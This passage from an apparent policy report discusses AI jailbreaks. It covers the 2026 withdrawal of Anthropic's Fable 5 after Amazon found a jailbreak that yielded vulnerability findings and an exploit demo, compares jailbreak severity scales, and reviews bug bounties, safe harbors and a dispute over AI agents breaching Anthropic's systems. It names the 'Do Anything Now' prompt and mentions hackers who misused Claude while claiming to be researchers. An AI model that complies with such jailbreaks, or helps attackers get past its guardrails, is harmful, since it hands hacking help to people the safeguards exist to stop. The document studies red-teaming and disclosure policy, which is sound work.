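The use of downloaded models is even harder to study because they run on people's own computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* could offer only anecdotes. Several people on X said they had used models that don't refuse requests to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower.

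Suppose a novelist jailbreaks a chatbot to write a sex scene between two adult characters. Nobody is deceived or hurt, and the scene is generally legal to write and read in the United States. The case for leaving the novelist alone is that adults should decide what they read and write in private, as they can with a word processor. Many people now write with chatbots run by a handful of companies, so those companies' tastes can restrict what people write more than any single publisher's could.

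The companies respond that a chatbot writes the scene itself, so it is more like a hired writer, who may turn down erotica, than a word processor. A company may also have practical reasons to refuse. Children use its product, it can't always tell who is an adult, and a business that puts the model in a homework app does not want it to write sex scenes. Users have no legal right to make a private company's model write something.

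Companies have very different rules about what their models may produce. Grok has companion characters for explicit sexual role-play, so the novelist's scene could be a jailbreak on one service and an ordinary use of another. Sometimes it is unclear whether a user has broken a rule at all. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard got images of nude women and bloody body parts from Grok with a simple prompt that had also worked on ChatGPT. The prompt never explicitly asked for such content, and Grok's terms already warn users that it may produce sexual or violent material in response to some prompts.

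This variety weakens the novelist's complaint, since a writer who dislikes one company's rules can use another service or download a model. It also makes the jailbreak less harmful, because the novelist could have got the scene elsewhere. A company is entitled to close the novelist's account, but sending a warning or doing nothing would be more sensible. Counting the novelist alongside the rocket engineers would only make jailbreaking look more dangerous than it is.

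That leniency makes sense only if the jailbreak is narrow. A novelist who uses a universal prompt such as "Do Anything Now" in private harms nobody, but if they post it online to help other writers, people who want malware can copy it too.

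## How serious a jailbreak is, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak that produces a love scene is less serious than one that helps someone attack a power station, but in mid-2026 companies and governments had no agreed way to measure the difference. This became a problem in June, when the US government forced Anthropic's newest model off the market over a jailbreak the company considered minor. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, on which that one would probably get the lowest score.

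### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest guardrails the company had ever used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped test those guardrails for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS notes, however, that the UK institute developed a narrower jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

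Researchers at Amazon soon found another jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, although a source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from the warning.

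Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

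Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to a list of approved organizations and to the company's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got it back on July 1.

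### What the order left unexplained

The order was a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes Lutnick's letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a license to export something. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He did not say which military-intelligence use worried him, or why a regulation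 about certain countries should prevent Canadians from using the model.

It is also doubtful that using a chatbot involves an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

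The government could reply that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But the regulations already exempt a program's machine-readable code from this kind of export control, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay reasonably concludes that access to a model should likewise not count as a release merely because the model could be imitated.

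Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit a dangerous jailbreak much better, because the government could identify what the model had revealed. But Lutnick's order restricted the two models and did not identify any such answer.

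The order also fit the problem poorly. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users.

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

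A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that a model and its answers are informational materials, which another export statute protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether Lutnick had the power to impose them.

### How bad was Amazon's jailbreak?

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. At first it described the results as a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

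The company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. If these results are right, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other available models.

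Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what they had found. Security executives also reportedly wrote an open letter about the shutdown.

Anthropic's description of this as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a little generous to itself. The company classes writing exploits as high-risk work that it aims to block on Fable 5, so its guardrails should have caught the demonstration, even if this exploit was easy. The weaker models' results show only that what Amazon reported to officials was unremarkable, not what else the same technique might have produced on harder code.

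The best argument for the government's caution is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the guardrails separate the public from hacking abilities that Anthropic says exceed those of nearly every human expert. When Anthropic launched its first Mythos model in April, it warned that the fallout for public safety and national security "could be severe" (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Officials who believed that warning could reasonably worry about a hole in the guardrails two days after Fable 5 launched, before anyone knew how large the hole was.

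David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials reportedly wanted jailbreaks blocked before Fable 5 could return, and the National Security Agency reportedly found bypasses of its own. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness." If Amodei turned down a short pause for both sides to look at the evidence, he probably made a mistake, though it would be easier to blame him if officials had told him what the evidence was.

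Nolan also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have justified a faster response, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic also objected more broadly that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release one. Every model has such weaknesses, and they will probably remain. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

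However, the administration did not apply the rule to every developer. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration before release. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime." The standard is narrower, but it still would not specify which jailbreaks a company with a Mythos-level model had to fix.

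Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but the government should have expected speculation when it gave no reasons for the order.

### The price of the fix

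Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also admitted that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities, so a user who tries Amazon's technique today may well get similar help from it. This supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor. It also suggests that the fix helped end the dispute more than it protected people.

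The 99% figure applies to one technique, and a different one might get past the guardrails more often. A broader test by CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is more important evidence. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined the guardrails from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had forced the model off the market. But the assessment comes from Anthropic's summary, and a statement from CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

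The fix can also hinder research. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, asked Fable 5 to find recent papers on jailbreaks. A classifier blocked the request, and Opus 4.8 took over.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Security teams have long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After the shutdown, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a similar scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

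An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The first axis is capability gain over the tools already available. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, if misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the good answers hasn't gained much.

The second axis is breadth, the number of different attack tasks the technique works on. A jailbreak that exposes only a single vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization measures how much work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets the full score, while a method that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

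Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many attack tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless example of SQL injection (a database attack) taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. This rule makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing result, but it does less to stop the company from choosing low scores on the four axes.

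Capability gain matters more than the other three axes because a score of zero on it ends the assessment. A prompt that is public, works on the first try and covers every kind of attack is still CJS-0 if it gives users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. If an assessor decides that it gives them a little more than other tools do, the other three axes also count, and the same prompt could be rated near the top of the scale. A small disagreement about capability gain can therefore produce a very large disagreement about severity.

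Anthropic and the government disagreed about the jailbreak's capability gain. On the company's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak had none and would be CJS-0. An official who suspected that it could reach even a few of Mythos 5's special abilities would have scored it much higher. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides that the experiment to run was testing the technique on problems that weaker models can't solve.

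### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a piece of logging software used in a vast number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and set off a worldwide rush to fix it.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about the flaw, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious, because no other tool could have found it. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets the same answer today has zero capability gain and a CJS level of zero.

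This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. A developer whose staff spend a week blocking something that a free scanner does will have less time for jailbreaks that matter. It also means that ratings need to be dated, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only about half a year. A jailbreak rated high in June could deserve a much lower rating by Christmas, and a government that restricted a model because of the first rating would need to check that rating again.

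Anthropic measures capability gain partly against other companies' models, and some of those are easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker could spend less than $300 to reliably jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The guardrails of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. If a careless company sells a capable model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less serious on Anthropic's scale. This is logical for a single jailbreak, since the attacker could use the weaker model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would have much reason to be the first to improve its guardrails.

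### CNAS's axes and 0DIN's score

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own proposal for judging jailbreaks by their universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is how many requests and subjects the jailbreak covers. Depth is whether it works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

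A third system comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested companies whose models are affected counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models affected counts for 15%. The remaining 60% depends on how well the technique transfers between subjects and how dangerous its output is.

| | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
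|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Capability gain | Unlocks | Danger of the output |
| How much the technique covers | Breadth, across hacking tasks | Universality, across all subjects | Flexibility across subjects |
| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How easily others can use it | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion | No separate axis |
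| How many companies' models it affects | No separate axis | No separate axis | 40% of the score |

Depth is a useful addition. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 depended on Claude carrying out long sequences of work, so a jailbreak that produced one forbidden answer before the model started refusing again would have been much less useful to the hackers. Anthropic's scale might reflect depth indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponization, but an assessor could easily miss it.

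0DIN's score and Anthropic's scale treat other companies' models very differently. 0DIN gives a jailbreak 4 points out of 10 for working on every model tested, whatever it produced. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak tends to rate lower if other models will give the same help. Both approaches make sense, because 0DIN's score is meant to identify weaknesses the industry shares, while Anthropic's scale is meant to measure how much an attacker gains by targeting one developer's model in particular.

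None of these systems accounts for where a company has installed the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can control a company's live systems. The same technique might make the chatbot write something rude and the other model delete a database. CVSS severity scores for software flaws have the same problem. According to the newsletter, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores because they leave out facts such as whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

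### Harms other than hacking

Anthropic designed its scale for cybersecurity and does not claim that it works elsewhere. The scale covers fraud only when the fraud involves hacking. But companies and governments will be tempted to apply an existing scale to other harms, so it is worth trying on them.

For biological weapons, capability gain should still be assessed first. A jailbreak that repeats a textbook is much less worrying than one that solves a problem a trained biologist is stuck on. Breadth is a worse guide. A technique that gave complete and correct instructions for only one dangerous pathogen would score zero for breadth, even though that pathogen might kill a great many people. An assessor could raise the final level, but a scale that needs overriding in the worst case should be changed.

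The Log4Shell comparison also works less well in biology. Scanners that could detect Log4Shell made an AI's answer less valuable to attackers and also helped defenders find and repair the flaw. If instructions for a pathogen spread widely, another copy adds less danger, but there is no equivalent of a software update to make people immune.

Capability gain is almost useless for judging jailbreaks that produce sexual images. If a jailbreak made a popular image generator undress photographs of real people, an assessor following Anthropic's method would find no capability gain, because apps that do this already exist, and would stop at level 0. The existence of those apps would not make a woman in one of the photographs any less humiliated. Each sexual image of a child may be a crime whether or not other tools can produce one. Capability gain is equally unhelpful for judging a jailbroken companion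 chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to commit suicide, because the danger does not come from any new ability.

CNAS's axes handle breadth better, because universality covers every subject and a narrow but dangerous jailbreak can still score high on unlocks. But CNAS places "already-available capabilities" at the low end of unlocks, so it would have the same trouble with the undressed photographs. For harms like these, it would make more sense to assess how many people the jailbreak could hurt, how badly, and whether it makes the harm easier or more common. A jailbreak on a free service with millions of users could do a lot of damage without giving anyone a new capability.

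### Who does the scoring

In June, nearly everyone who assessed Amazon's jailbreak had some stake in the result. Anthropic wanted its product back. Amazon was an investor, a business partner and a seller of its own AI services. The administration had an ongoing dispute with Anthropic and an order to defend. Moussouris was independent of all three, but she received the report from Anthropic.

Researchers met this problem before Fable 5. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that even FAR.AI finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it. A shared scale would help somewhat, because a researcher could ask which axis the company disputes, but it would help much less if the company always made the final decision.

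CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a fix to limiting access to verified users or, in the worst case, shutting off the model. This is better than a letter sent on a Friday night, and testing other companies' models would have quickly confirmed or refuted Anthropic's main defense. The weakness is that neither agency is independent of the administration, and CAISI's parent department issued the June order.

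Resilient Cyber prefers an outside standards group such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, which has been developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, but the argument is still a good one. People would not trust software makers to run the only rating system for their own bugs, and they have no better reason to trust AI companies to do so for jailbreaks. The most practical arrangement may be for the developer to publish a first score with its reasons, and for an outside group to check disputed scores.

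The industry has moved toward a common scale but doesn't appear to have adopted one. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The forum's support makes it more likely that large companies will use the same terms, but they would still be grading their own products. By early December, there was no sign that the government had agreed to base its decisions on the ratings.

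In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing what advanced models can do. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous without its guardrails, but officials would still have to decide how serious a particular jailbreak is.

### Anthropic's release pause in November

Five months after the government took Fable 5 away, Anthropic chose to hold back its own models. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, Amodei said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and said no incident had prompted that delay.

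The pause is partly an answer to the June dispute. Anthropic argued in June that it could safely sell a model with imperfect guardrails, because jailbreaks would be either narrow or expensive and its monitoring would catch the rest. It evidently no longer thinks its present filters are good enough for whatever comes next. This makes the administration's general worry look more reasonable than it did in June, but the government could still have been wrong about Amazon's jailbreak, which could have been trivial even if the filters needed work.

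A voluntary pause also has advantages over an order. Customers don't lose a product they depend on, as British hospitals reportedly did in June, and the company can decide what to fix without a 90-minute deadline. But the company also decides when its filters have improved enough. A severity scale could be most useful here, because Anthropic could commit to a rule such as releasing no model while testers can still find a CJS-3 jailbreak within a set number of hours. Outsiders could then check whether Anthropic had followed the rule.

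### What changed for researchers

Before June 2026, a researcher who reported a jailbreak could expect a fix, a reward, a closed account or no reply. Now the report could also help get a product withdrawn from hundreds of millions of users. Researchers therefore have more influence, but companies have a stronger reason to control who tests their models and to insist that each finding is minor. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan.

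The influence of a jailbreak report also depends on who makes it. Amazon's chief executive, unlike a doctoral student, could reach senior officials in an evening. A large company could also use a jailbreak to damage a competitor, or at least be suspected of it. This is another reason to have someone neutral reproduce a finding before the government acts on it.

A developer may also share a researcher's private report with the government. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. CNAS's proposed process would go further by having federal agencies authorize public disclosure. This would raise serious First Amendment problems if researchers needed permission to publish a paper, but they would have little to fear if officials were only deciding what they themselves publish.

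The student in variant A can use the draft scale to prepare the report. The prompt unlocks a class of questions about attacking software, so it should score fairly high on breadth. If it works on the first try and the answers are ready to use, it should also score high on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is uncertain, but the student can test it by asking a few weaker models the same questions, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings. If the weaker models answer just as well, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the student has no reason to alarm anyone.

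The student partly controls the discoverability score. It should be at or near zero while the student keeps the prompt confidential. Posting the exact wording would raise the score to the maximum and could raise the overall level, even though the model would be no more capable.

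## Bug bounties, researcher access and safe harbors

Jailbreaking a model without the developer's agreement breaks the developer's terms, even if the person reports the jailbreak privately. Developers can permit this kind of security testing through a bounty program, which pays people to find particular weaknesses, or through researcher access, which gives approved people an account with fewer restrictions. They can also offer a safe harbor, a promise not to punish anyone who follows published rules, whether or not the developer knows them.

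### What permission changes

Permission removes most of a jailbreaker's legal risk, because contract, hacking and copyright law all depend on what the company allowed. A company can't win a suit for breaking a rule it agreed to waive. Under the CFAA, the company that runs the computer normally decides who has authorization, and under Section 1201 a copyright owner can let someone bypass its digital lock.

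A company's permission cannot make illegal output legal, so Britain is setting up a separate scheme for testing whether models will produce child abuse images. A company's safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors either, although they would struggle to prove that a tester with a written invitation lacked authorization.

An invitation's protection also depends on its wording. If a company invites someone to get biology answers out of a model, the invitation is no defense for using the account to read other customers' conversations.

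### What the bounties pay for

Paying outsiders for jailbreaks is a recent practice. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic was then starting to offer up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It offered up to $25,000 in another round in 2025, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and up to $35,000 by May 2026 under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

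The table compares that bounty with Anthropic's July 2026 program for Fable 5, the bounties OpenAI ran in 2025 for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the AI bounty Google opened in October 2025. The entries on legal protection at OpenAI and Google come from the review in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

| | Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Anthropic, Fable 5 program | OpenAI, biology bounties | Google, AI bounty |
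|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Security researchers | Invited testers and applicants OpenAI accepts | The public |
| In scope | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of biology questions | Hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | A universal jailbreak that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | Attacks that make an AI product leak data or take harmful actions, but not jailbreaks |
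| Pay | Up to $35,000 | Not stated in the announcement | $25,000 for the first success | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Not stated in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement | Reasonable notice before publication |
| Legal protection | No promise in the published terms | Not stated in the announcement | General promise not to sue, extended in 2024 to some model-safety research | None as of early 2024 |

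Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a special version of its newest model, with the same classifiers that customers face. They may use it only for authorized testing. This access is much safer for researchers than a paid account, because the company knows why they are sending unusual prompts.

Under the non-disclosure agreement, a tester may say that the program exists and that they took part, but may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. They also may not describe the classifiers or reveal the questions. This secrecy is reasonable for questions about biological weapons, but it makes the program a poor fit for a doctoral student, who needs to publish. Anthropic also decides at its own discretion whether a finding earns a reward.

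Anthropic's written promise not to sue belongs to a different program, its public bounty for security flaws in its infrastructure and code. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic put jailbreaks out of scope for that bounty and gave an email address for reporting them. Anyone can also submit a universal jailbreak related to biological threats through a form, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Someone who finds a jailbreak without an invitation therefore has several places to send it, but no clear promise of protection for having found it.

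An accepted tester is better off than the table suggests, because an invitation to attack the model is strong evidence of authorization. The Fable 5 program is more ambiguous. Anthropic invited researchers to submit hacking jailbreaks that "they discover in Fable 5", which sounds like an invitation to look for them. But the announcement doesn't waive the ban on jailbreaking, so a cautious researcher would ask Anthropic before looking for any.

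Google's terms make an exception for its own testing programs, but the exception offers very little protection to jailbreakers Google hasn't separately invited, because its AI bounty excludes jailbreaks. Google said such problems needed long-term work and asked users to report them through the product.

None of the bounties in the table pays for evidence of discrimination or copied artwork.

### Fewer guardrails for approved researchers

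In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted cybersecurity professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The new Cyber Verification Program combines two earlier programs and has three tiers, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*.

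Access to a model whose classifiers the company has switched off is more useful to a penetration tester than to someone studying guardrails, who can't measure how well a classifier works when it is off. It could still provide a baseline for measuring how much a jailbreak reduces the model's capabilities.

Some researchers need more information rather than fewer guardrails. Longpre and colleagues found that research often requires some view of a model's internal workings and a version that won't change during an experiment. Companies rarely provide either.

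They also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. Applicants without connections might hear nothing at all. These reports came from informal discussions among people already doing such research, so they don't show how common favoritism was, but a program that doesn't explain its rejections will have difficulty showing that it is fair.

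### Cathedral and Anthropic's payroll

Permission can also fail after the test. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic bought from other companies, not by jailbreaking Claude.

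Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. It confirmed that they had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user records, but not customers' conversations with Claude.

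Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, and the two sides disagreed about what the bounty allowed. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

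Anthropic's rules, at least as they stood in May, supported each side in part. Researchers could not deliberately read communications, and could exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it existed. Opening Slack messages appears to conflict with the first rule. But the policy offered $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for flaws that another company would have to fix, so Anthropic evidently expected some reports about outside software.

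It is less clear whether Anthropic could authorize an attack on that software. A company can let someone look at its own salary records, but it can't waive the rights of the vendor whose product stores them. A researcher in Cathedral's position would need the vendor's permission too.

The finding itself seems to have been valuable. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, had a commercial reason to emphasize the finding's importance.

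Under the May policy, Anthropic promised not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic therefore decides whether researchers keep that protection, even when their findings embarrass it. It may well be right about Cathedral's conduct, but the promise guarantees jailbreakers little in a dispute.

### Seven companies in early 2024

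Longpre and colleagues wanted to take that decision away from the company. Their March 2024 paper had 23 authors, including Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney had banned. They reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that none fully protected research into model safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered partial protection. Anthropic and Meta limited it mostly to traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, and kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the result. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor.

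In the same review, the researchers found an appeals process for account suspensions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't check whether the suspensions were unreasonable.

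According to the paper, fear of suspension also led some researchers to choose safer subjects, or to wait and see what happened to the first person who tried something. It led others to share results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to repeat.

### Longpre's two safe harbors

The paper asks companies to make two voluntary promises. One, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, including under the CFAA or Section 1201. It would cover tests for any output the usage policy forbids, so a researcher looking for racist hiring advice would have the same protection as one looking for malware.

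In return, researchers would have to obey the law and the company's disclosure policy. Such policies typically set out when to report a flaw, how long to wait before publishing, how to protect people's privacy and what to do with the most dangerous findings. In a dispute, researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court, and the company would not have the final word on whether they had acted in good faith.

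This promise would cover only civil suits, because a company can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues asked governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for people who test whether models will produce illegal content.

The technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for their tests. It is difficult to tell which accounts belong to researchers, and the paper offers two solutions.

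One proposal is to let trusted outside organizations, such as universities and nonprofits, approve researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data. The paper suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that already connected AI companies with researchers.

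The alternative is an independent appeals process for researchers whose accounts a company has suspended. An appendix combines this with advance registration. A researcher would file a form giving their name, access key, affiliation, research topic, timetable and the forbidden subjects they expected to test. If the company's monitoring later flagged the account, staff would check for the form.

If there was no form, the company could suspend the account. If there was one, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure policy. If it still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to someone independent, with a decision within a set time such as 30 days.

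This plan is practical for a university laboratory, but it partly contradicts the paper's own principle. Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on how people behave, not who they are, yet the appendix's first check is whether the account belongs to a recognized institution. Southen had no institution behind him and would apparently have failed that check, although the proposal was meant to protect evidence like his. A better version would let an independent researcher find a university or nonprofit to vouch for a particular project.

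### Would criminals claim the protection?

Under the proposal, a company would judge good faith by conduct, after the fact, so merely claiming to be a researcher would achieve nothing. This is meant to address the objection that criminals would make that claim. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who misused Claude in 2025 made it, as did many of the attackers whose records Cisco Talos collected.

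This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbor. The 2025 hackers broke into real organizations and stole data, so they could not reasonably be said to have acted in good faith. A company would also lose very little by offering one, because the threat of a lawsuit from Anthropic was probably not deterring a foreign intelligence service.

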